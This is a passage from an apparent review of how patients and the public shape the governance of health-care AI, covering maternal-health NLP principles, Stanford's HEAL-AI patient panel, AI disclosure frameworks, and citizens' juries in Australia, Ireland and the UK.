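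The disclosure rule is also unclear about what counts as a clinical decision, so a hospital may not have to mention an AI scribe or an AI-drafted reply to a refill request. The suggestion that developers build tools to help patients talk to their providers has more support, because several participants had asked the chatbot for this kind of help.

Several workshop participants noticed that the chatbot did not name its sources, and a healthcare worker on Prolific asked for transparency about them. They probably wanted to check the answers. The researchers also considered the people who had written the sources, and described a "paradox of reuse". If a chatbot answers questions with what mothers wrote on a forum, fewer mothers will visit the forum, and the next chatbot will have less to learn from. A link at the end of an answer satisfies the participants' request, but it may not help the forum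 much unless readers follow the link and post something.

### Missing values

None of the nine principles is devoted to safety, privacy or performance, which the two Prolific groups favoured. Privacy appears as a single recommendation, which the preprint and the AAMC page list under agency and the conference paper lists under data sources. Accuracy hardly comes up, apart from a suggestion that researchers help the public understand that models can make things up.

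Accountability is covered even less well. The preprint and the AAMC page call for a clear system of recourse for patients who are unhappy or confused about the use of a tool, but the conference paper does not. No version deals with liability, although physicians care a great deal about it. Participants' requests for fewer warnings and more readable answers did not become principles either, and the conference paper omits them.

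The workshop group's preferences are better represented in the principles. Inclusiveness, which that group was more likely to choose, is the subject of two principles, while autonomy, which birthing people also favoured, is the subject of one. Of the 20 quotations that accompany the nine principles, nine come from the workshop, six from healthcare workers and five from birthing people. Five principles have no quotation from the birthing group. Quotations are a crude measure of influence, since researchers choose them partly for clarity and some workshop participants may have given birth. But they suggest that the workshop participants, who had just heard lectures on bias, had more influence on the list than the patients on Prolific.

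The researchers may have preferred to write down what earlier guidelines had missed, since those guidelines already covered safety and accuracy and hardly anyone would dispute that a medical tool needs both. That is a sensible aim for a research paper, but a hospital that adopted only these nine principles would have no principle requiring it to check whether a chatbot's answers were right.

The principles can also conflict. A developer who wants to support the whole person should create new datasets, read what mothers write on social media and run long studies, but under the principles on measurement and data sources, the same developer should be wary of excessive data collection and surveillance. On the AAMC page, Antoniak and colleagues say the list is in no particular order and readers should treat it as a set. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank their four principles either, but they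 provided procedures for resolving conflicts.

### Assistive tools and late-night questions

Workshop participants had high hopes for NLP in health care, but they agreed unanimously that tools for maternal health should be assistive and not autonomous. They liked the idea of software that reduces paperwork, helps departments coordinate care or trains staff in cultural sensitivity, but tools for making decisions were unpopular. The researchers had recordings from only half of the discussion rooms and report no vote, so "unanimously" probably means that nobody in the material they analysed argued for autonomous tools.

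Scribes and drafted replies seem to fit this preference, because a clinician approves the text. But if she signs drafts without reading them, nobody has checked the text, and the tool is replacing her judgment rather than assisting it.

Birthing people were warmer towards chatbots, but the uses they wanted are harder to classify as assistive or not. One wished that the chatbot had existed during late-night feedings with a newborn, partly "to make me feel like I wasn't alone". Another wanted quick answers when unsure what was happening. No clinician is there to check the replies in the middle of the night. Such a tool assists the patient, who still makes her own decisions, but some workshop participants may have been thinking of tools that assist clinicians. Antoniak and colleagues connect the workshop's view with holding onto the human and the birthing people's view with agency, but they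 do not say what a developer should do if the two conflict.

The birthing group had reservations too. The person who worried about nurses and doulas still liked the idea of typing fears into a bot instead of "going down rabbit trails on search engines". Another pointed out that people already diagnose themselves on the health website WebMD, and thought more such tools could be dangerous.

*Beyond Judgment* (2026), an exploratory survey of 107 mothers, suggests that the late-night user was not unusual. Some mothers turned to language models when they expected criticism of how they cared for their children, or when nobody else was available, such as late at night or when a partner was away. Freedom from judgement mattered more often to mothers in joint families, where they live with other relatives. Most mothers valued emotional warmth from people more than from AI and did not see the models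 as a replacement for relationships. Their enthusiasm is more modest than the 2023 quotations might suggest, and fairly compatible with the workshop's position.

The researchers were more cautious than the birthing people. They wrote that practitioners should be "ready to abandon" NLP for maternal health if it has no clear benefits. They argued that the models had limited abilities and well-known weaknesses, and that spending on them might delay solutions that need no new technology. Models have since improved so much that the argument about their abilities is dated, but spending on them could still delay other solutions, such as hiring more midwives.

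This advice may be the most useful in the paper for a hospital, although it is not among the nine principles and no participant in the paper asks for it. But Antoniak and colleagues do not say how large a benefit must be, who should judge it or how long a hospital should wait.

### Earlier guidelines on sepsis and Alzheimer's disease

A team at Duke had already dealt with some of these questions for Sepsis Watch, a tool described in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). Sepsis Watch is a deep learning system, not a language model, and uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets for improvement and frankly discussed turning the system off if it missed them. An external board oversaw the system's safety and effectiveness.

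Antoniak and colleagues name Sepsis Watch as one of the two projects closest to their own. They also claim that earlier guidelines had not raised power dynamics in the care team or the political implications of measurement, and had often focused on weaknesses of machine learning instead of the social systems around it. This does not accurately describe Sepsis Watch. Sendak and colleagues treat their tool as a "socio-technical system", and their introduction names "power hierarchies" among the things that shape its development and use.

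The way the tool works shows the hierarchy. A nurse watches the risk scores on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about every high-risk patient, but is explicitly instructed not to diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The team gave nurses this role because an earlier system had worn out the staff with alerts, producing more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients. Staff had cancelled 86% of the notifications.

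Measurement was also political, though less obviously. Experts do not agree on a definition of sepsis, but the federal government requires hospitals to report how well they follow a treatment protocol and publishes assessments of their quality. The Duke team set its main goal in terms of that federal measure, so the regulator's choice of what to measure helped determine the software's purpose.

The two projects differ in their attitude to the hierarchy. Sendak and colleagues mostly took it as given and fitted the tool into it. They recommend that developers define the problem in context, build relationships with stakeholders, respect professional discretion and keep collecting feedback. The maternal health team wants developers to improve the hierarchy and to respect the patient's discretion, where the Duke team emphasized the professional's. It also consulted patients. The Sepsis Watch team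 consisted of clinicians and technical staff, and an anthropologist conducted 27 interviews with stakeholders such as clinicians, technologists and administrators, but patients are not mentioned in either group.

The other close precedent is Ulla Petti's work on software that looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in the way people talk. Petti's Cambridge thesis, *Automatic Detection of Early Signs of Alzheimer’s Disease in Speech and Language* (2024), identifies a lack of ethical guidelines as one of the field's main problems and offers suggestions for writing them. Antoniak and colleagues say they build most directly on Petti's research because it also deals with language data. Ethical guidance for NLP in a single area of medicine was therefore not new. But the chatbot in the maternal health study answers questions rather than analysing a patient's speech, which raises different issues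 about sources, advice and human contact.

The study's own bibliography contains further precedents, including research on whether models should optimise for patients' health or institutions' costs, which is surely a question about the politics of measurement. It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that the study applied existing concerns about power and measurement to language tools in maternal care and tied them to particular people and risks, such as a doula who might lose her work or a patient whose data might reach a prosecutor.

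### Whether the principles transfer

The preprint offered principles for "healthcare" in general, with maternal health as a test case. The published version narrows the wording, changing "healthcare traditions" to "maternal health traditions" and, in the principle on agency, "the person seeking care" to "the birthing person". Antoniak and colleagues still describe the themes as a blueprint that can transfer to other areas. They suggest understaffed primary care, people looking up their own symptoms, and models that factor race into estimates of disease severity.

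The maternal health study argues that maternal health concentrates problems that also exist elsewhere, including bias, misinformation and unequal care teams. Studying an extreme case is a good way to discover problems, but it provides little evidence of how serious they are in other places. The argument is also in tension with the study's claim to novelty, which depends partly on maternal health being unusual enough to need its own ethical studies.

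Some of the principles should apply easily in other areas of medicine. A cancer clinic can find out whose work a chatbot would replace, and it can include patients in the design. The advice on storytelling would be less useful to a radiology department. Legal exposure matters a great deal in abortion care and perhaps in addiction treatment, but much less for a broken wrist. Other fields might also need principles that this list lacks. In intensive care, for example, many patients cannot speak for themselves, so a principle about the patient's agency would have to account for relatives. The list alone does not show how well it would work in other fields, and the researchers did not test it in a second one.

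### Later use

The main institutional use of the principles is on the AAMC Center's own page, which calls them "foundations" and is written for people who use NLP for research or clinical decision support. The researchers wrote the page themselves, so it is not an example of independent adoption. In an earlier version of the principles, Antoniak and colleagues wrote mostly of "birthing people", while the newer text uses "people who give birth" and "the expectant person". The nine headings remained the same in substance.

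The paper by Antoniak and colleagues had only 15 citations in mid-2026, according to a University of Colorado record. *Human-Centric NLP or AI-Centric Illusion?* (2024), for example, lists it in its bibliography. However, there appears to be no published account of a hospital or developer using the nine principles to choose, change or reject a tool, and no study testing whether teams that follow them build better tools.

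Other researchers could check parts of the derivation because the team has made its survey responses public. The chatbot questions are another possible source. In her 2024 slides, Antoniak listed examining them more closely as the next step, perhaps along with measuring how much empathy the chatbot showed in its replies.

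## Stanford's patient panel for hospital AI tools

Stanford Health Care, a California hospital system that treats more than a million patients a year, asks a standing group of patients about particular AI tools before deciding whether to adopt them. The patients work with Stanford University's Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI). Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, a paediatric cardiac anaesthetist who also studies bioethics, lead the lab. It reviews all kinds of AI, so only some of its findings concern language models.

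The lab received $1 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US research funder, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. Stanford Impact Labs and the hospital system also contributed, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*. The hospital system therefore helps pay for the lab's reviews of its tools. This is normal for an internal review, but it means HEAL-AI is not an outside reviewer.

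### Ethical review before the panel

Stanford was reviewing AI tools before it had a patient panel. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh et al., 2024) describes its method, the FURM assessment, meant to identify "fair, useful and reliable" AI models. Staff simulate how much good a tool would do given the number of people available to act on its output, estimate its costs, and interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethics. The interviews cover seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, non-maleficence and autonomy. Unlike the nine maternal health principles, these require someone to ask whether the tool has been tested for safety.

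The first six assessments show how much ethical concerns influenced the hospital's decisions. None of the tools assessed was a chatbot or drafted messages.

| Tool | Patients a year | An ethical concern | Result by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | About 1,400 | Meant to help non-white patients and women, but most patients screened would be white | Went ahead |
| Better documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Could raise patients' own costs | Went ahead |
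| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from scans | About 5,800 | Unclear who would act on the scores | Did not advance |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Might favour patients who already seek care more | Did not advance; nursing costs too high |
| Spotting heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Other patients might wait longer for a heart tracing | Did not advance; too few patients |
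| Detecting sepsis caught in hospital | About 2,700 | Nobody had tested the model in a clinic | Did not advance; would need outside money |

Callahan and colleagues give money or small patient numbers as the reason three of the four stalled tools did not go ahead, and give no reason for the fourth. The billing tool went ahead even though it could cost patients money. They say a project succeeds if it helps many patients, can cover its costs, and raises only ethical concerns that the hospital can monitor or fix. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that ethical advice at Stanford affects how the hospital introduces a tool more than whether it does so.

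### The patients

HEAL-AI began with 10 patients in autumn 2024 and had 14 by April 2026. It recruited them from the hospital's existing programme for patient and family volunteers. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* describes one member, Eric Gries, as "handpicked". Gries cared for his wife while she had a mechanical heart pump and then a heart transplant, and later for his brother-in-law, who also had a heart transplant.

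According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, the members differ in health conditions, disability, race, age and profession. Some had long careers in computer science and others were new to AI. The lab trained them in person in the basics of AI, invites them to Stanford's AI events and pays them for their time, but does not state the rate. The patients on Prolific in the maternal health study had no such preparation. Members of a standing panel can also remember what the hospital promised about the previous tool.

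### One assessment from start to finish

HEAL-AI's *Our Process* sets a target of 30 days for an ethical assessment. The steps are roughly these, though some of them may overlap:

1. The team proposing the tool meets the lab and explains how the tool works and where it would fit into clinical work.
2. The lab interviews developers and the clinicians planning the introduction, the staff who would use the tool, and patients. It speaks to eight to ten people per tool.
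3. The lab gives panel members a plain-English explainer. It covers what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff.
4. Four panel members discuss the tool on a Zoom call with a moderator from the lab. They look for ethical problems and say how they would want the hospital to resolve them.
5. The lab analyses the transcripts by theme and drafts a report with recommendations.
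6. The whole panel can comment on the draft and suggest changes. A group of AI ethics experts also checks that it is complete and that its recommendations are strong enough.
7. The lab sends the final report to the proposers and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides.

In the interviews, the lab looks for what Char calls "value collisions", points on which groups want different things from the same tool. *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by Char, gives the example of a model that predicts death so that doctors can talk to patients in time about the care they want. One interviewee recalled being asked whether the model could find patients with less than 24 hours to live. The hospital would then keep those patients under observation without formally admitting them, so their deaths would not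 count in its statistics. The interviewee was disgusted by this plan, which a test of the model's accuracy would not have uncovered.

Panel members have more control over the wording than participants in the maternal health study had, because they see the draft. The lab still writes the explainer, runs the discussion and chooses the themes. The lab's account of a tool's likely benefits also depends partly on the people who want the hospital to adopt the tool.

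### Who can ignore the advice

The Data Science Executive Committee consists of leaders from the hospital system and the medical school. It can accept or ignore a recommendation, and neither the panel nor the lab has a vote. This level of participation is roughly consultation or placation, two of the rungs that Arnstein's ladder classes as tokenism.

The lab also coaches proposers, giving them direct feedback so that they can make "the strongest possible case" to the committee. A team that hears about a problem early may fix it, which is better for patients than a critical report that arrives too late. But a reviewer who helps proposers succeed may become too sympathetic to them, and changes made during coaching leave little trace. HEAL-AI says it sometimes helps the hospital reject a tool, but it doesn't identify any rejected tools or say how many there were.

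Some tools never reach the panel. Stanford Health Care says in *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* that it assesses any new AI tool before adoption. But Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, told Becker's Hospital Review in *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* that a separate process first determines whether a tool needs an assessment. Software that transcribes a Zoom meeting, for example, would not. That seems sensible, but whoever runs that first check also decides which tools patients get to discuss.

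### Insurance appeals and clinic notes

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three sample reports. They cover RadiRead, which helps radiologists write reports on scans; an AI scribe; and a pair of language-model tools for challenging insurers who refuse to pay.

Mello explained the two insurance tools in Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026). About half of appeals by patients or hospitals succeed, but Stanford does not have enough staff to appeal every denial. One tool uses past cases to identify the denials an insurer is most likely to reverse. The other finds missing information in the patient's record and drafts the appeal letter.

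*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lab's assessments found a very limited understanding of generative AI and its weaknesses among some of the Stanford administrative staff who prepare requests to insurers. These staff would check such drafts, but they might not notice an invented fact in a fluent letter. The hospital could be liable for fraud if it submitted something false.

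They also warn about tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. Suppose an insurer has wrongly refused to cover a type of rehabilitation for years and has usually rejected the appeals. A tool trained on those results would rank similar appeals low, and the hospital would stop making them. The insurer would then have even less reason to change, and its old mistakes would look like correct decisions in the data. A hospital could appeal some low-ranked refusals to test the ranking, although this would take some of the staff time that the tool is supposed to save.

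Mello and colleagues do not separate what patients noticed from what staff or the lab noticed. They recommend training staff and giving users a way to report false information generated by a model, but they do not say what Stanford changed. In June 2026 Mello said the hospital had both tools, so the concerns evidently did not stop either one.

The scribe is DAX Copilot. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) describes a Stanford pilot in which clinicians recorded visits with a phone app and the software sorted the conversation into the patient's history, the examination, results, and the assessment and plan. Physicians reported less burnout and found the software easy to use. Unlike other drafting tools, it records the patient, who can refuse before the recording starts. Mello and Char have since published a sample consent for such a scribe. This is probably the most concrete product of the lab's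 language model work that a patient might come across, though other hospitals were also asking permission to record visits.

### Alarms and blood tests

The panel seems to have influenced decisions about alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, according to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*. The summary gives no example of a tool that the hospital altered, delayed or dropped as a result. These subjects mostly concern predictive software rather than language models, but they show why a patient's view might differ from a data scientist's.

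In a teaching case that Mello uses in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, software alerts a nurse when a patient's estimated risk of sepsis reaches 25%. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 15%, it would catch more cases, but nurses would receive more false alarms and might start to ignore the alerts. Technical skill can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. HEAL-AI asks the panel how it would divide the risk between missed cases and false alarms.

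Mello also lists whether a patient can safely stop having daily laboratory tests among the things AI might predict. The night-time blood draws may have come up in discussion of such a tool. A hospital could easily count the money it saved by running fewer tests and forget that someone has to wake the patient for each one.

In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (2026), Mello, Char and two panel members, Sudip Nag and Chiquita Tuttle, judged the panel's first year a success. They found patients' insights useful and said that involving patients had not slowed the assessments. They wrote that people with long experience of the hospital could point out problems in the clinical work where a tool would be used. All four have a stake in the panel, so their account is informed but not independent.

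Better evidence would be a record of each recommendation, what the committee did with it, and whether patients were better off, but no such record appears to have been published. Char's slides list whether recommendations lead to action as a subject for future research.

### Ask, tell or neither

The lab's interviews also informed advice on whether to tell patients about AI. In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) begin by noting that doctors rarely mention the software that interprets heart tracings or the reference summaries they consult, although these affect treatment. But US consent law requires doctors to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and surveys suggest that AI would matter to many people. In one survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if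 their physician relied on AI.

Mello's slides list arguments on both sides. Patients may care about a doctor's judgement and not about how the doctor reached it, and they may understand little about AI. On the other hand, a clinician can explain it, and candour may build trust, especially since the use of AI will come out anyway if there is a lawsuit. A hospital has three options for each tool: ask for consent, tell patients without asking, or do neither. The choice depends on two factors:

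- **Risk of physical harm.** This includes how risky the tool is, how likely an error is to get past the staff and reach the patient, and how serious the harm would be.
- **Opportunity to act.** A patient might be able to opt out, or to change her behaviour in a way that protects her interests.

The case for disclosure grows stronger as both increase. If a hospital discloses its use of a tool, Mello recommends that it explain what the tool does, the basics of how the tool works, the clinician's role, why the hospital believes the tool improves care, how the hospital monitors its performance, and any choice the patient has.

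According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello, Char and Xu reject the simpler rule of disclosing every tool because it would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode trust. When a hospital does not tell individual patients about a tool, they still want it to be open about its use of AI in general and to involve patients in governance. A patient panel then partly replaces individual notices, since a few patients learn about the tool in detail on behalf of the rest.

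There is a good argument for this arrangement. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, published by Bioethics Today, the bioethicists Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London point out that hospitals do not seek each patient's consent to their purchasing standards or sterile procedures. The institution has to make such decisions well, with some attention to what patients prefer, and getting consent does not make an unsafe tool safe. But if the panel's scrutiny is part of the reason for not telling other patients, the panel's membership matters more.

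### An AI-drafted message

This framework could apply to at least two of Stanford's tools. Before the panel existed, Stanford reviewed the use of GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. The review covered only ethics, and Callahan and colleagues say they did it "so the project could proceed to a pilot phase", which suggests that nobody expected a refusal. The hospital has also tested a model that drafts explanations of scans and laboratory results for a doctor to edit and send. The Stanford researchers who evaluated it left patients' perspectives for future studies, according to Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results*.

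If an AI draft tells a patient that her refill is ready, an error would seldom hurt her, a clinician has probably checked the text, and she could do little with a notice about AI. The low risk and the notice's limited use to her both favour neither asking for her consent nor telling her. A draft that answers a question about chest pain after a new drug could do serious harm if it gave false reassurance and the clinician missed it. A patient who knew that software wrote the first version might check the advice or phone the clinic, so the hospital should at least tell her. The risk also depends on how carefully doctors read the drafts. If they approve them in two seconds, the case for disclosure is stronger, although making doctors read the drafts would be a better remedy.

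The second factor has a weakness, because a patient's choices depend partly on the hospital. A hospital that offers no alternative, such as a reply written by a human on request, leaves patients less able to act on a notice, and by this reasoning it has less duty to give one. Mello, Char and Xu limit the problem by also counting changes in the patient's own behaviour, but a hospital that wanted to say little could still exploit this weakness.

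Surveys of patients point to a broader duty. In one that Mello, Char and Xu cite, 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. According to Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare*, 71% of the 243 people who answered a Patients Association survey in Britain considered being notified very important, but only 10% said that anyone had clearly informed them. Neither figure is limited to risky tools. A patient may want to know who wrote her a message about a refill, even if she would do nothing differently. Cavalier and colleagues at Duke took much the same view.

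The worry about overload has some merit, because general survey answers don't reliably predict how people would feel about a notice on every message. The worry about trust has less support for messages. The AI label at Duke lowered satisfaction only slightly, though that experiment could not measure the effect of seeing dozens of labels a year. A short line at the end of a message, with a link for anyone who wants more, would be consistent with the surveys and add little burden. The framework is better suited to deciding when a patient needs a conversation or a choice.

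Stanford can legally decide whether to tell patients that AI was used in a message, because California's disclaimer rule exempts messages a clinician has reviewed. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told Medical Economics in *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that existing consent law does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases either. A Texas hospital has less freedom because it has no such exemption.

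### When no clinician checks

Mello, Char and Xu considered only tools that a human oversees, because autonomous ones were rare in health care. They have since become less rare, and in January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check its decisions at first, but it is meant to work alone later. A hospital applying the framework to such a tool should probably ask for patients' consent, because the first factor matters more without a clinician to catch errors, and patients can go to a doctor for the renewal instead.

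Stanford has run a trial of autonomous AI. HEAL-AI's resources include an article about it whose title mentions equity, bias and bottlenecks in care, but the lab's summary doesn't include the panel's verdict. That verdict would be useful because participants in the maternal health workshop wanted tools only to assist. The lab is also developing FairFlow, a program that simulates how a tool would affect different groups in use. A model might be equally accurate for everyone and still help some patients less, for example because they cannot get to the extra appointment it recommends.

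### Fourteen people and a rich hospital

Four people in a discussion cannot represent a million patients. HEAL-AI selected panel members for variety in several respects, but its description of the panel does not mention language, income or insurance. Patients who speak little English or have a poor internet connection would struggle with an English explainer and a Zoom call. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a paper on Singapore, warns that recruiting whoever is convenient, particularly from advocacy groups, favours people who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already have good connections to the health system. A volunteer programme at a university hospital in Silicon Valley has much the same risk, and training its members makes them better at the job but less like the patients they represent.

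A survey reaches more people than a panel. Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout* reports that UC Davis Health, also in California, emailed over 9,000 patients before introducing a scribe and received about 1,900 answers. Nearly half of those who answered thought the tool would improve care, and the hospital used the results to decide how to introduce and explain it. But a survey would be unlikely to uncover something like the plan to hide deaths from the statistics, because nobody would have known to ask about it. A hospital could use a survey to find out how common a worry is and a panel to understand it.

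Capacity is a harder problem, because in 2024 Stanford's data science team could complete one FURM assessment a month and hoped to put three to five projects into use each year. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools. Even a much faster panel could discuss only a fraction of those, so most of a large organisation's tools would have to get a lighter check or none.

Few hospitals have the ethicists, data scientists and grants that Stanford has. Many US hospitals are rural and short of money, and the legal scholar Glenn Cohen and colleagues doubt that they could carry out even an independent audit for bias, according to the Greenwall Foundation. HEAL-AI plans a playbook for different types of tool to help such hospitals. It already shares sample reports and some templates, but lists its guide for moderating patient focus groups as "coming soon". A small hospital could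 perhaps use Stanford's report on an AI scribe, since many hospitals buy the same product, and ask a few of its own patients what is different locally.

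## Citizens' juries and public deliberation in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom

Stanford's panel advises one hospital system, which recruited the members from its own volunteers. Governments and regulators make rules for whole populations, and one way to give the public a say is a citizens' jury, in which a small group of citizens, selected partly by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Australian researchers held one on AI in health care in 2023, and an Irish patient organisation held another. In 2026 a British charity organised a similar deliberation for a commission advising the UK's medicines regulator. All three dealt with health AI in general, so their findings apply only indirectly to scribes, chatbots and other language models.

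### How a citizens' jury works

The method comes from political science. Its first versions appeared in the United States and Germany in the 1970s, according to Carter, Aquino and Carolan's *Supplementary methods and results* (2024). Organisers write a question, send invitations at random and pick a group of volunteers that resembles the population. The group receives balanced information and has time to question experts. Facilitators then help it to agree on an answer, which is supposed to inform policy directly.

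Organisers send invitations at random, but some groups volunteer more readily than others, so they use quotas to select the jury from the volunteers. Suppose, for illustration, that a jury of 30 needs 12 people who left education after school and 11 graduates, and that 15 school leavers and 60 graduates volunteer. A school leaver then has an 80% chance of a place and a graduate about 18%. With further quotas for age, gender and region, the organisers need software to find a combination of volunteers that meets them all.

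In a design workshop, people who know a problem first-hand, such as nurses who will use a tool, produce a prototype or a list of requirements that can be tested. Jurors recommend rules for people outside the jury, so organisers may exclude those who work in the field. The Australian jury excluded anyone who worked in a clinical occupation or was directly involved in developing or introducing AI, whereas the maternal health study deliberately recruited healthcare workers.

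A jury also differs from a workshop because it has to vote on which statements go forward, whereas a workshop can end with several ideas and an unresolved argument. A vote does not by itself make a principle right, but it makes the jurors, rather than an analyst, responsible for the final list. Participants in the maternal health study had no such control over the nine principles.

### Thirty Australians and four experts

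Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, describe what they believe was the first nationally representative citizens' jury on the subject. The jury considered under what circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

In February 2023 the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit recruitment agency, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly selected households, and 109 eligible people (1.8%) replied. The agency selected 31 of them to match the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two withdrew and one replacement joined, leaving a jury of 30. Each juror received A$1,015 plus travel, meals and a hotel room, and the organisers lent computers and taught Zoom to those who needed it.

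The jury broadly resembled the Australian population. A third of the jurors lived outside the major cities, compared with 28% of the population, and 13% had a postgraduate degree, compared with 9%. One juror was Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, which is roughly proportionate to the population, although one person can hardly speak for so many communities. People who could not take part in a group discussion in English were not eligible.

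The jury lasted 18 days. For the first 15, jurors worked online and watched four short videos by experts, who explained what AI is, how screening and diagnosis work, how AI might help and how it might cause harm. Each expert reviewed the drafts of the other three. Jurors posted questions, and after ten days they listed what they still did not know so that the researchers could look for answers. They also practised asking critical questions and learned about cognitive biases.

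They then met in Sydney for about 18 hours over three days. In small groups they discussed benefits, harms and bias, and listed issues that might need a recommendation. The researchers sorted these into draft categories, which the jury revised. Groups of four to seven drafted the recommendations in their own words, and the whole jury commented, redrafted and voted. A recommendation needed 24 votes, or 80% of the 30 jurors. Two jurors were ill and missed the weekend, so the effective threshold was 86% of the 28 present.

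This is far more preparation than participants had in any of the American projects so far, except Stanford's panel. The maternal health workshop allowed 30 minutes for discussion. However, all four experts also co-wrote the paper, so the people who supplied the evidence helped to report the verdict. They could correct one another's mistakes, but an outside sceptic might have noticed something that all four took for granted.

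Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they gave jurors too long to think up questions for the experts and then struggled to answer them all. They also report that some jurors needed significant support during a demanding process, and that there was too little time to polish the wording. Audiences have asked why anyone should trust a single jury. The organisers reply, correctly, that running more juries would have made each process shallower, but this does not establish whether another 30 people would have agreed.

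### The Australian recommendations

The jury made 15 recommendations in ten categories. The most ambitious was a national charter for AI in health care, managed by an independent body. All stakeholder groups would have seats on this body, and its chair would be independent of the health system and investors. The charter would cover underrepresented and rural people, the environment, national security, ethics and human rights.

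A request for a new institution is understandable after weeks of hearing about benefits and risks, and people who disagree about the technology can often agree that it needs independent oversight. But a charter and a board leave most of the difficult decisions for later. A clinic deciding whether to tell patients that AI drafted a reply would still have to wait for the new body to write a rule.

The jurors did not want to keep AI out of hospitals. They recommended that access to it should be a universal right of all Australians. But they attached conditions:

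- Evaluators must keep checking that the benefits to patients and staff outweigh the harms.
- A system must perform at least as well as current practice before regulators approve it.
- Developers must tell the regulator what a system is for, what data they trained it on and where it fails.
- Health workers must have training in a system before they use it with patients.
- Monitoring must be mandatory and include bad outcomes and misuse.
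- Patients need guidelines that protect their rights, including the choice to refuse AI.

Other recommendations called for independent review of research, trials that reflect real clinical practice, and a funded programme to educate the public.

The jurors agreed unanimously on 13 of the 15 recommendations. Two jurors worried about extending the right of access beyond citizens and residents. Another objected to compulsory diversity in training data, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. This objection is reasonable for language in particular, since a speech recogniser for an Aboriginal community might work best if its developers concentrated on how people there speak.

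The jury's near-unanimity is less impressive because some recommendations are worded in ways that are difficult to vote against. Training data "must strive to be adequately representative", for example, and the jury would "encourage and consider" free and open-source software. The recommendations also do not settle what to do when they conflict, such as when a tool outperforms current practice on average but does worse for rural patients. Jurors with more time might have considered some of these cases.

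Some concerns that jurors raised in small groups did not become recommendations of their own. Jurors worried that AI would reduce human contact and empathy, and they wanted complete separation from the insurance industry and prosecution for misuse of private data. The final text mentions privacy mainly as a reason to prefer open-source software. The jury also didn't require a human to check an AI system's output, although participants in the maternal health workshop and the UK deliberation considered human involvement essential.

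### Applying them to language models

Two of the three examples in the invitation involved language: software that searches a hospital's records for people who might have dementia, and software that analyses how people talk for signs of depression. But the jury's case studies were about screening and diagnosis, so jurors learned about tools that classify patients rather than tools that write to them. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations are broader than the evidence, and that other cases might have led to other judgements.

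Most of the recommendations still translate fairly easily. The applications in this table are extrapolations and did not come from the jurors.

| What the jury recommended | What it might mean for a language model |
|---|---|
| Perform at least as well as current practice | Compare a scribe's notes with the notes clinicians write now, including what each leaves out |
| Train staff before clinical use | Show clinicians fluent drafts that contain an invented fact |
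| Report misuse and bad outcomes | Record errors that reached patients as well as those a clinician caught |
| Let patients refuse AI and hear about alternatives | Offer a visit without a recording, or a reply that a person has written |
| Use data that reflect Australia's diversity | Test speech recognition with many accents and dialects |
| Consider free and open-source software | Prefer a model that the hospital can inspect and run itself, if it is good enough |

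The choice to refuse goes further than the American rules on disclosure. A patient cannot refuse an AI draft she does not know about, so a hospital that followed this recommendation would have to tell her about AI even when a doctor had approved the text, which California's law does not require.

Two earlier British juries considered a trade-off that the Australian one avoided, whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. Carter and colleagues report that these juries of 18 people met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, and that jurors preferred accuracy to explanations only in the health scenarios. Jakesch and colleagues found a similar preference for performance in a clinic. Language models complicate the choice because they can produce convincing explanations that do not describe how they reached their answers. Jurors who knew this might value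 explanations even less.

### Ireland, and the choice of a voting rule

IPPOSI, the Irish Platform for Patients' Organisations, Science and Industry, ran the Irish jury. The organisers of such a jury have to decide how jurors will choose which recommendations go forward. One option is to count supporters, as in Australia. Another is to have jurors vote on a five-point scale and pass a recommendation if at least 80% of them could at least live with it.

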